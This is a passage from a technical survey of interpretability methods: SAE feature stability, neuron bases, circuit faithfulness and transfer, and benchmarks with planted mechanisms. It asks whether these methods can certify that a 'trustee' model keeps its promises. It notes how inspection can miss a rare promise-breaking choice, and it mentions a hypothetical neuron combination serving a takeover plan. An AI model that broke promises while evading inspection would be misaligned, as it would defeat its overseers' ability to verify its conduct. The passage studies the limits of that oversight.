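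Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be absent from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So some features must be much more likely to reappear than others.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations of one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which at most 64 could be active at a time. They took one dictionary as the reference and counted, for each feature i in it, the number X_i of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability is

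p̂_i = X_i / 95.

The mean was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The difference from the 30% on Llama could be due to the different model, the dictionaries being an eighth of the size, or the test comparing only decoder directions.

The researchers called a feature stable if its probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Labels for stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings.

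To test how much the unstable features mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues masked features, setting their strengths to zero before the decoder rebuilt the activations. Because unstable features are less active, the researchers masked four for every stable one. Masking many unstable features made the reconstruction only slightly worse and had a modest effect on GPT-2's next-token loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Masking far fewer stable features did much more damage.

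### Two ways to describe one plane

A feature that doesn't reappear from one training run to the next might correspond to nothing in the network, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something that is there.

Take the dictionary from the trustee example and make a second one by reversing every direction:

- b₁ = (−1, 0)
- b₂ = (0.5, −0.866)
- b₃ = (0.5, 0.866)

Either dictionary can represent any point in the plane using at most two of its entries. The point (2, 0) is 2a₁ in the first and 2b₂ + 2b₃ in the second. The point (1, 1.732) is 2a₁ + 2a₂ in the first and 2b₃ in the second. If every list of activations h is as likely as its opposite, −h, an SAE with all its directions reversed has the same average loss as the original, so the loss doesn't favor either one. The largest cosine between an entry of the first dictionary and an entry of the second is 0.5, so by the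 0.7 rule they share no features, even though they describe the same plane.

The data can favor one of the two dictionaries. If the three original concepts almost always occur one at a time, the first dictionary needs one entry where the second needs two, and its L1 penalty is half as large. This advantage disappears when concepts blend and the activations spread over the whole plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same ambiguity in GPT-2. The unstable features of one run covered much the same region of activation space as those of another, even though the individual directions differed. In an artificial dataset with known features confined to a region of few dimensions, the SAEs likewise recovered the region but not the features. Using a measure called effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of features really fills, the researchers found that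 unstable features filled 59–65% of the available dimensions, and stable ones about 80%.

Knowing the region helps an inspector a little, but a region with more than half of the dimensions doesn't narrow the search much. The choice of dictionary can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose the trustee breaks its promise when its activations point along b₃. The second dictionary has a feature for this, which an inspector could label "about to break the promise". In the first, the same state is a mixture of "promise" and "large sum", which both also occur in games where the trustee pays, so an inspector who checked that dictionary one entry at a time would find nothing wrong.

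### Larger dictionaries and plausible labels

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on Pythia in different runs overlapped less as the number of features grew, although longer training increased the overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) argues that SAE features are not the basic units of a network's computation. It shows that the features an inspector gets depend on the size of the dictionary, and that an SAE trained on another SAE's features can break them into more specific ones.

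A larger dictionary can even make a general feature less reliable. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary with one feature for words that start with the letter L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then fail to activate on "lion" because the specific one activates instead. A feature labelled "will break the promise" could have similar gaps that are not apparent from its label.

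A sensible label doesn't show that the network learned the concept either. Researchers usually get labels by having a language model describe what the texts that activate a feature have in common. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) obtained plausible labels in this way from SAEs trained on transformers (the usual design for language models) whose weights were still random. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still reflect patterns in the text it receives. An inspector therefore needs to compare the results with those from an untrained copy of the network, as with the chess probe.

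### Rare features and rare choices

If unstable features hardly affect what the network does, as the masking results suggest, it may not matter that each run finds different ones. This is a good argument when the goal is to understand a model's typical behaviour, but it is weaker for certifying a rare choice, because the masking test measures an average.

Suppose one feature decides whether a trustee language model breaks its promise, and it matters at one token in a million. If masking the feature raised the loss at that token by 5, a very large change, the average loss would rise by only 0.000005. That increase would be too small to notice, even though the feature controls every breach. An investor who risks 49,995 to gain 5 can tolerate at most one breach in 10,000 games, which is one token in a million if each game has 100 tokens.

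Rare features are also the ones a single dictionary is most likely to miss. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired least often were the ones that appeared in no other run. Judging by their labels, most of these features seem to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, but one of them could still control an important choice even if their average effect is small.

An inspector could train several dictionaries and examine every feature in all of them. If a feature has a probability p of appearing in each run, the chance that at least one of k runs contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a feature with p = 0.05, the inspector needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. For p = 0.01, the inspector needs 299. The inspector would still have to recognise the feature's importance among a very large number of others.

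Most attempts to fix this problem try to make the dictionaries agree with each other. Gerasimov and colleagues list several, including tying features to typical examples in the data, combining SAEs from different seeds, grouping features by how often they should be active, ordering them so that the first few already give a rough reconstruction, and training on text generated by the model. Their own method pools features from many runs, removes near-duplicates, keeps those most likely to reappear and briefly trains the result. The new SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed the activations almost as well. But the method discards features that seldom reappear, which is a drawback for an inspector worried about a rare one.

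Two SAEs with the same design, data and seed will agree perfectly, whether or not their features are correct. One study found good matches between features in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed, which probably contributed to the result. A certificate based on SAE features should at least still hold when the seed changes, and it would be more convincing if the inspector, not the committer, chose the new seed.

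### Going back to single neurons

The network's weights fix its neurons, so two people inspecting the same network start with the same list of neurons, without depending on the random seed of a second model. Until recently, the objection to using neurons was that most seemed uninterpretable, but several studies from 2026 have weakened that objection.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what a block of neurons does to its input. Across 13 published transcoders, a substantial share of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons. These features corresponded to the same thing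 in the network from run to run, while the others varied more and had changed less from their random starting values. The features that vary between runs may therefore depend more on the dictionary's training than on the network.

Nick Cammarata makes the boldest case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped develop the superposition account and now thinks it is largely wrong. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now says the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes inhibit it.

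As an alternative to superposition, he proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An inspector who saw only the final neuron might think these meanings were unrelated.

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. He describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black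 Box Assumptions* reports that it has not been peer-reviewed.

Press coverage often compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from Cammarata's work at OpenAI in 2023. The blog post *I Can See Everything* points out that the two are not comparable. The earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. This is still a large increase from 1.7%, although better tools and a different definition of success may both have contributed.

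In November 2026, Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and others followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes that paper's main test of sparsity. For each token, the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each layer of a Qwen model and set the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model they tested raised the loss by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the loss increase within the same limit. Larger models needed a smaller share, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number per token grew about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. An inspector of a large model would therefore have many more active neurons to account for at each step, and the 2.9% is again an average that could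 hide a rare choice.

Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each neuron researchers understand limits the possible explanations for its neighbours. He says the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is less hopeful. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose.

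Nanda's other objection matters more for a certificate. He worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. If 3% of neurons are not understood, which is an optimistic figure, a choice that depends on 20 neurons picked at random has a 46% chance of depending on at least one of them. Even if every neuron had a correct label, the inspector would still have to know what neurons do in combination. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and a choice may depend on a group much larger than a pair.

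## Circuits and whether they predict behaviour on new kinds of input

Circuit researchers look for the components and connections that together carry out one behaviour, such as keeping a promise. An inspector who found the right circuit could ignore the rest of the network when judging whether the trustee will pay. This helps only if the same components also determine the choice in games unlike those the inspector studied.

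### How to find a circuit

Researchers choose a task and write pairs of inputs that differ only in what matters for the task. They then use activation patching, the method Jenner and colleagues applied to the chess network. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the network:

1. a clean run on the original input, which records every activation
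2. a corrupt run on the altered input
3. a patched run, in which the researcher swaps one component's activation for its value from the other run and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

Putting a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Putting a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient. Researchers can also patch a single edge, which is a connection from one component to another. They keep the components or edges with the largest effects, call them the circuit, and ablate everything else to see whether the behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common formula for the circuit's faithfulness:

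f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m measures performance on the task, G is the full network, C is the circuit with the rest of the network ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs like the full network, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

The toy trustee shows what the procedure can miss. The clean input is an investment of 50, for which the network returns 75, and the corrupt input is an investment of 10, for which it returns 15. Copying unit A's activation from the corrupt run into the clean one lowers the repayment from 75 to 15. Copying B's or C's changes nothing, because B is zero in both runs and C has zero weight in the output. The circuit is therefore A alone, with a faithfulness of (75 − 15)/(75 − 15) = 1. But for an investment of 200, this circuit returns 300,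 while the network returns nothing.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

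GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from some positions in a text to others. The researchers made corrupt prompts by putting three unrelated names into the same sentence templates. Then they worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's activation only along chosen routes and so separates its direct effects from those that pass through other heads. They found three main steps:

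- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads use this signal to turn later heads away from "John" (S stands for the subject of the sentence).
- Name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, the researchers replaced the activations of everything else they studied with averages over the three-name prompts. This method, called mean ablation, removes whatever varies between names while keeping the grammar. The circuit's logit difference was then within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

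Even so, the circuit was incomplete. When the researchers ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and then ran a harder test, removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, the two should still perform alike. They did for randomly chosen groups of heads, but a search for the worst groups found some that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So a circuit can reproduce a network's normal behaviour well and still be a poor guide to what the network does when something disturbs it.

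The circuit led the researchers to a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when they added a sentence about Mary, the correct answer, but only 0.4% of the time when the added sentence was about John, whose name was already repeated. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Still, the circuit correctly predicted the model's behaviour on a kind of input they had not used to find it.

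### The same heads on changed prompts

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on prompts that mention the indirect object two or three times. The circuit is described as rejecting repeated names, so it should fail on these prompts, but it did much better than the full model. The faithfulness scores in their table are the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

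| Mentions of the indirect object | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness of original circuit | Faithfulness after adding edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 0.77 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.79 |

With three mentions, the circuit implies odds of about 24 to 1 for the right name, while the model's own odds are about 3.4 to 1. The circuit's odds are higher because the test removes the information that makes the new prompts hard, which is that "Mary" repeats too. In the original prompts only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes the path that carries this fact to the duplicate token heads but no such path for "Mary", and the test ablates every path outside the circuit.

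Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. All 26 heads and 110 edges of the original circuit reappeared, with 10 extra edges for two mentions and 20 for three. So although the set of heads was the same, an inspector who relied on it would have been far too confident in the answer.

### How the test affects the score

A faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. When they retested the indirect-object circuit, ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with those from a single corrupt prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with an average. The original score was 87%,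 but some combinations of methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. In small networks compiled from known programs, even the correct circuit depended on the type of ablation.

The score also varied widely from prompt to prompt. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. An investor cannot use an average faithfulness score as p, because circuits with the same average can agree with the network at different rates. A circuit with 87% of the network's logit difference on every prompt always makes the same choice as the network. A circuit that matches the network's logit difference on 93.5% of prompts and favours the wrong answer equally strongly on the other 6.5% also averages 0.935 − 0.065 = 0.87, but it makes a different choice on 6.5% of prompts.

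Bayat Makou and colleagues found that many studies also inflate the result by keeping all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A committer who wants a good score could pick from many methods, so the inspector should choose the method before anyone sees the results.

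### Simplified models that part from the original

Besides ablating everything outside a circuit, researchers simplify what remains, for instance by reducing an attention head's activations to a few dimensions they can plot. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such a simplification still matches the original model on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then reduced the activations that determine which positions an attention head attends to, to the four dimensions that mattered most in 1,000 training sequences.

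On bracket patterns from training, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. A different simplification, in which each attention head looks at exactly one position, matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

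Models trained to complete Java code showed similar gaps. For words that had appeared earlier in the program, simplifying one head left 75% of predictions unchanged on Java and as few as 61% on other programming languages. A likely reason is that the simplification keeps the features that vary most in the sample, while features that are faint or rare there can matter a great deal on other inputs, as unit B does in the toy trustee.

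### Tests of transfer

Since 2025, several groups have tested directly whether circuits still work on new kinds of input. In the broadest comparison, Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, and tested it on the other variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Overall, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. Any shortfall larger than the measurement noise counted as a failure, so some failures were small, but others were large. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and then names the contents of one box. A circuit that scored 0.93 when the question concerned the first object scored 0.27 when it concerned the eighth.

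Circuits often transfer better when the input changes less. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), swapping activations in a subject–verb agreement circuit moved the model's preference 82% of the way to its target with new subjects and 85% with new verbs. But the circuit stopped working when the researchers added an adverb at one point in the sentence. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports good transfer in some settings where only the prompts or only the expected answers changed. When both changed, the circuits often failed even though the full models could still do the task, so those models must have relied on something outside the circuits.

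Counting shared edges is a poor substitute for such tests. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) was 0.54 for circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred only one way. *Discursive Circuits* (2025), which examines how models link sentences through relations such as cause and contrast, also found that the circuits for two relations did not transfer better when they overlapped more.

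Rai and colleagues also showed that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. The circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. When the researchers mixed the two tasks in one dataset, the usual procedure returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. An inspector who studied a trustee in a mixture of games could similarly mistake two rules for one.

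### Predicting the answer from the circuit

These studies test whether the circuit still describes the network, but an investor cares more about whether it helps predict what the network will do. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 13 language models. The models solved a median of 87.4% of sums written in digits, but only 36.4% of the same sums written in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each model, the researchers located the 1% of units that contributed most to sums in digits, then measured how much each sum in words relied on them.

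When a model barely used these units, it almost always got the sum wrong. When it did use them, it was more likely to be right, but not certain to be. The median correlation between use of the circuit and a correct answer was 0.38 in English, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. On one of the models, entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's output is, predicted correct answers about as well as the circuit in English and better in Spanish and Italian. Entropy can be computed from the output probabilities without looking inside the network. The circuit did add some information that entropy lacked.

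*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that features with a causal role in a model's behaviour predicted correct answers off distribution better than features chosen without regard to causes. This supports the usual preference for interventions over correlations, but *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) complicates that preference. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly, much as "return half" and "return half of any sum up to 300" both fit the trustee's early games. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a network would follow on new ones, yet ablation showed that some of these patterns worked against the rule they predicted. A pattern can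 therefore help predict behaviour without causing it, but to use it this way, an inspector needs many similar networks whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known.

### Several explanations for one network

A circuit that passes every test may still be one of many that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues call this non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), and demonstrated it on networks small enough to check every candidate. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), they found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, and more than one consistent interpretation of a given circuit. They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. Two different algorithms each fitted in several places, passing a test in which changing a step of the algorithm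 must have the same effect as changing the matching activations.

With XOR, the choice of explanation hardly matters for prediction, because there are only four possible inputs and all the explanations agree on them. It matters when explanations that agree on the tested inputs disagree on others. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two algorithms for adding numbers on a clock face that show how this can happen. On a 12-hour dial, 4 is at 120 degrees and 6 is at 180. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 300 degrees, which is 10. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two positions, which lies in the direction of 150 degrees, and doubles that angle, which also gives 10.

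The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other on the dial. To add them, the Clock algorithm sums their angles and gets 420 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Their midpoint is the centre of the dial, which has no direction, so the Pizza algorithm gives no answer. For numbers at angles a and b, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((a − b)/2)|, so the signal is weak whenever the two are nearly opposite. A network can compensate by using several dials that turn at different speeds. But an inspector who had tested only numbers close together would not know which algorithm the network used, or that some sums might be less reliable than others. Friedman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that small networks trained on the same simple task can learn qualitatively different algorithms.

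Researchers disagree about how much of the variety among circuits in larger models is real. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation. The same tests detected a difference in small networks they had trained to use two separate mechanisms.

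*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found contrary evidence when it varied choices a researcher could reasonably make, such as the type of ablation, the metric and the wording of the prompts. The resulting circuits were more alike than random ones of the same size, but they differed in both their edges and what they did. The study covers one model and one task. Some of the variation comes from the sample of prompts, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that this variation persists in GPT-2 small even when researchers calculate each component's effect exactly instead of estimating it.

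*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a more stable search, which is guaranteed to find the same circuit if someone changes up to a stated number of examples in the dataset. Despite the paper's name, this guarantee covers the search rather than the circuit itself. It would apply equally to the toy trustee's circuit of unit A, which stays the same however one edits a set of investments below 100.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

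If the circuit changes with the prompt, an inspector can look for a separate explanation for each prompt, as *Query Circuits* (2025) does. Its circuits for individual indirect-object sentences had an average overlap of only about 0.3 with the circuit for the whole task, although the circuits for one sentence and five paraphrases of it shared a common core.

Attribution graphs apply the idea to much larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced blocks of neurons with transcoder features and graphed how strongly the features active on a single prompt influenced each other and the output. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for another state changed the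 answer to that state's capital.

The researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. The figure reflects their judgement and is not an error rate. An inspector relying on such graphs would often have no good explanation for the trustee's choice, and could not draw a graph until the game's exact input was available.

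### Conditions for a valid interpretation

Faithfulness scores compare outputs, so a wrong explanation can pass if its errors cancel. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) treats an explanation as a sequence of steps, each matched to part of the network, and proposes axioms that the steps should satisfy. One axiom, component equivalence, requires each step to introduce little error by itself. Another limits the error that builds up over successive steps, since ten steps that are each wrong on 1% of inputs could together be wrong on as many as 10%. A third, prefix replaceability, concerns the effect of replacing the network's opening steps with the explanation's version of them. The paper presents the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

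Researchers check these conditions on a sample of inputs. If the sample is random, the results extend to unseen inputs from the same distribution, with the same kind of error bound as the rule of three, but not to a new kind of input. For example, "Return half the sum" would satisfy all three conditions for the toy trustee on every investment up to 100. The axioms do help locate a failure, because an inspector who obtains new inputs can check which step breaks down.

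### What the inspector may infer about the trustee

Suppose an inspector has tested a trustee network on investments of up to 100 from single investors and found a faithful circuit for repayment. An investor now wants to entrust 200, or to invest as part of a group. The circuit is useful if the inspector can run the network on examples of the new game. Where the circuit and the full network disagree, something outside the circuit affects the choice, and the inspector can look for it. If the network hardly uses the circuit in the new games, de Varda and colleagues' results suggest treating that as a warning. The circuit may also suggest which games to try, as a circuit did for Wang and colleagues.

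An inspector who cannot run the new game has much less evidence. In Rai and colleagues' transfers, a circuit still described the model in 63% of cases. That is close to the two-thirds that the first investor needed, but it is not a repayment rate, because a trustee could keep its promise through a different mechanism or break it while using the same one. The figure also comes from variants that researchers chose, on tasks the models could already do. The inspector has good evidence of what causes repayment in the games already tried but no value of p for the others, and more prompts of the same kind would not provide one.

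## Testing the tools on networks whose mechanism is known

A circuit can pass every test of faithfulness and still be the wrong explanation, and in an ordinary trained network researchers have no known correct explanation to check it against. Even the well-studied indirect-object circuit is a doubtful standard. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin et al., 2024) measured how often GPT-2 small's answer changed when one component's activation was replaced with its value from another sentence. Replacing some components outside the published circuit changed the answer more often than replacing some inside it. Replacing the output of the first layer's block of neurons, which the original study had not examined, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. If researchers graded a new search method against the published circuit, they would count finding this block as an error.

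To learn how often a method is wrong, an inspector needs networks whose mechanism someone put there on purpose, so that the correct answer is known. Researchers have made such networks by compiling a program into weights, training a network to follow a chosen circuit, and fine-tuning a language model (training it further) to have a behaviour that it then hides.

### Programs compiled into weights

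Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x" at each position in a text. For "xacx", the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr works out which values each step of the program can produce and gives each variable its own directions in activation space. Steps that act on a single position become blocks of neurons, and steps that move information between positions become attention heads. In the finished network, one block marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. The marks and averages take up two of the network's 14 dimensions, and the input takes up the other 12. A method passes the test if its explanation matches the program.

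These networks are unusually simple. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their concepts are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing them into fewer dimensions, but this can change the mechanism, so that it is no longer known. One compressed network still sorted numbers almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the original compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible position. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

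### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues took compiled circuits and trained new networks to follow them. Their training procedure combines three penalties:

- The network pays a penalty for wrong answers.
- It pays a penalty if swapping in an activation from another input, at a component of the intended circuit, has a different effect from the same swap in the compiled program.
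- It pays a penalty if a swap at any component outside the circuit changes the answer.

Without the last penalty, components outside the circuit often performed part of the computation. Even with it, the answer key is reliable only for the kind of input used in training. If training covered only investments of up to 100, the toy trustee would incur no penalty if its intended circuit were unit A alone, although unit B matters for larger investments.

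The collection contains 86 small networks, 85 trained to follow compiled programs and one trained to follow a simplified indirect-object circuit. These circuit-trained networks resemble ordinary networks more closely than Tracr's compiled networks do. When the researchers pruned each kind of network at a range of settings, the accuracy of the circuit-trained networks had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinary ones, compared with 0.57 for the compiled ones. The circuit-trained networks are also harder to inspect. For most programs, ACDC, a leading search method, did at least as well on the compiled network as on the circuit-trained one, so testing it only on compiled networks would overstate its performance.

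The researchers score each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. They compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing each connection that has little effect on it. Edge attribution patching is faster and estimates effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Node-based subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off. A randomly drawn ACDC score would be higher than one from edge attribution patching 91% of the time, and higher than one from subnetwork probing 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which used circuits that people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. The researchers could not distinguish ACDC from a version of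 attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps.

The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks matched their circuits perfectly, and small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them.

### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods on language models of up to 8 billion weights. The tasks include indirect-object sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For circuits, they avoid grading a single one, because its score depends on how many connections the researcher chose to keep. They measure faithfulness f at many sizes and calculate

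CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. The best possible score is 0, for circuits that match the full network at every size. This measures agreement with the network's behaviour, not with a known mechanism, so they also trained one small network on an indirect-object circuit with Gupta and colleagues' approach and calculated the AUROC.

| Search method | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) |
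|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over steps | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of outputs and inputs, no interventions | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The top four methods score almost equally on GPT-2 small, but their scores on the known circuit range from 0.28 to 0.81. Patching every connection, the most exact way to measure individual effects, did worse on the known circuit than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and they note that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several connections together. Even the best method ranked a connection outside the circuit above one inside it in about a fifth of such pairs.

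The benchmark's other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. In 17 + 25, for example, a model might store the 1 that it carries from the units column. If an inspector has found the right features, then copying their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted result. These are the averages across layers for Gemma 2 2B, one of the models:

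| Concept | Directions trained to fit the concept | Single coordinates | SAE features | All activations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (science questions) | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Right answer (science questions) | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Carried digit in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

A coordinate is one number in a layer's list of activations. In all 16 comparisons across the two models with SAEs, SAE features scored lower on average than single coordinates, though sometimes by only a point. These coordinates belong to the running total that passes between layers, so the result doesn't show whether the neurons in Cammarata's essay are better units than SAE features. Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to fit a concept, generally did best. But it has to start from a hypothesis about what the model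 computes, so it can't give inspectors the list of unsuspected concepts they wanted from SAEs.

Every method did about as well as chance on the carried digit in Gemma. Either they all failed or the model adds without a carried digit, and nobody knows which, so it matters to test the methods on networks whose mechanism is known. The concept tests also leave out every example that the model gets wrong. An investor would want the tests to focus on those examples, since the dangerous cases are those in which the trustee does something its designer didn't intend.

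### Behaviours planted in language models

Nobody can compile a full language model from a program, so researchers train a model to show a chosen behaviour, and training determines the details of the mechanism. They can then check a tool's findings against what the model tends to do, but not against how it does it.

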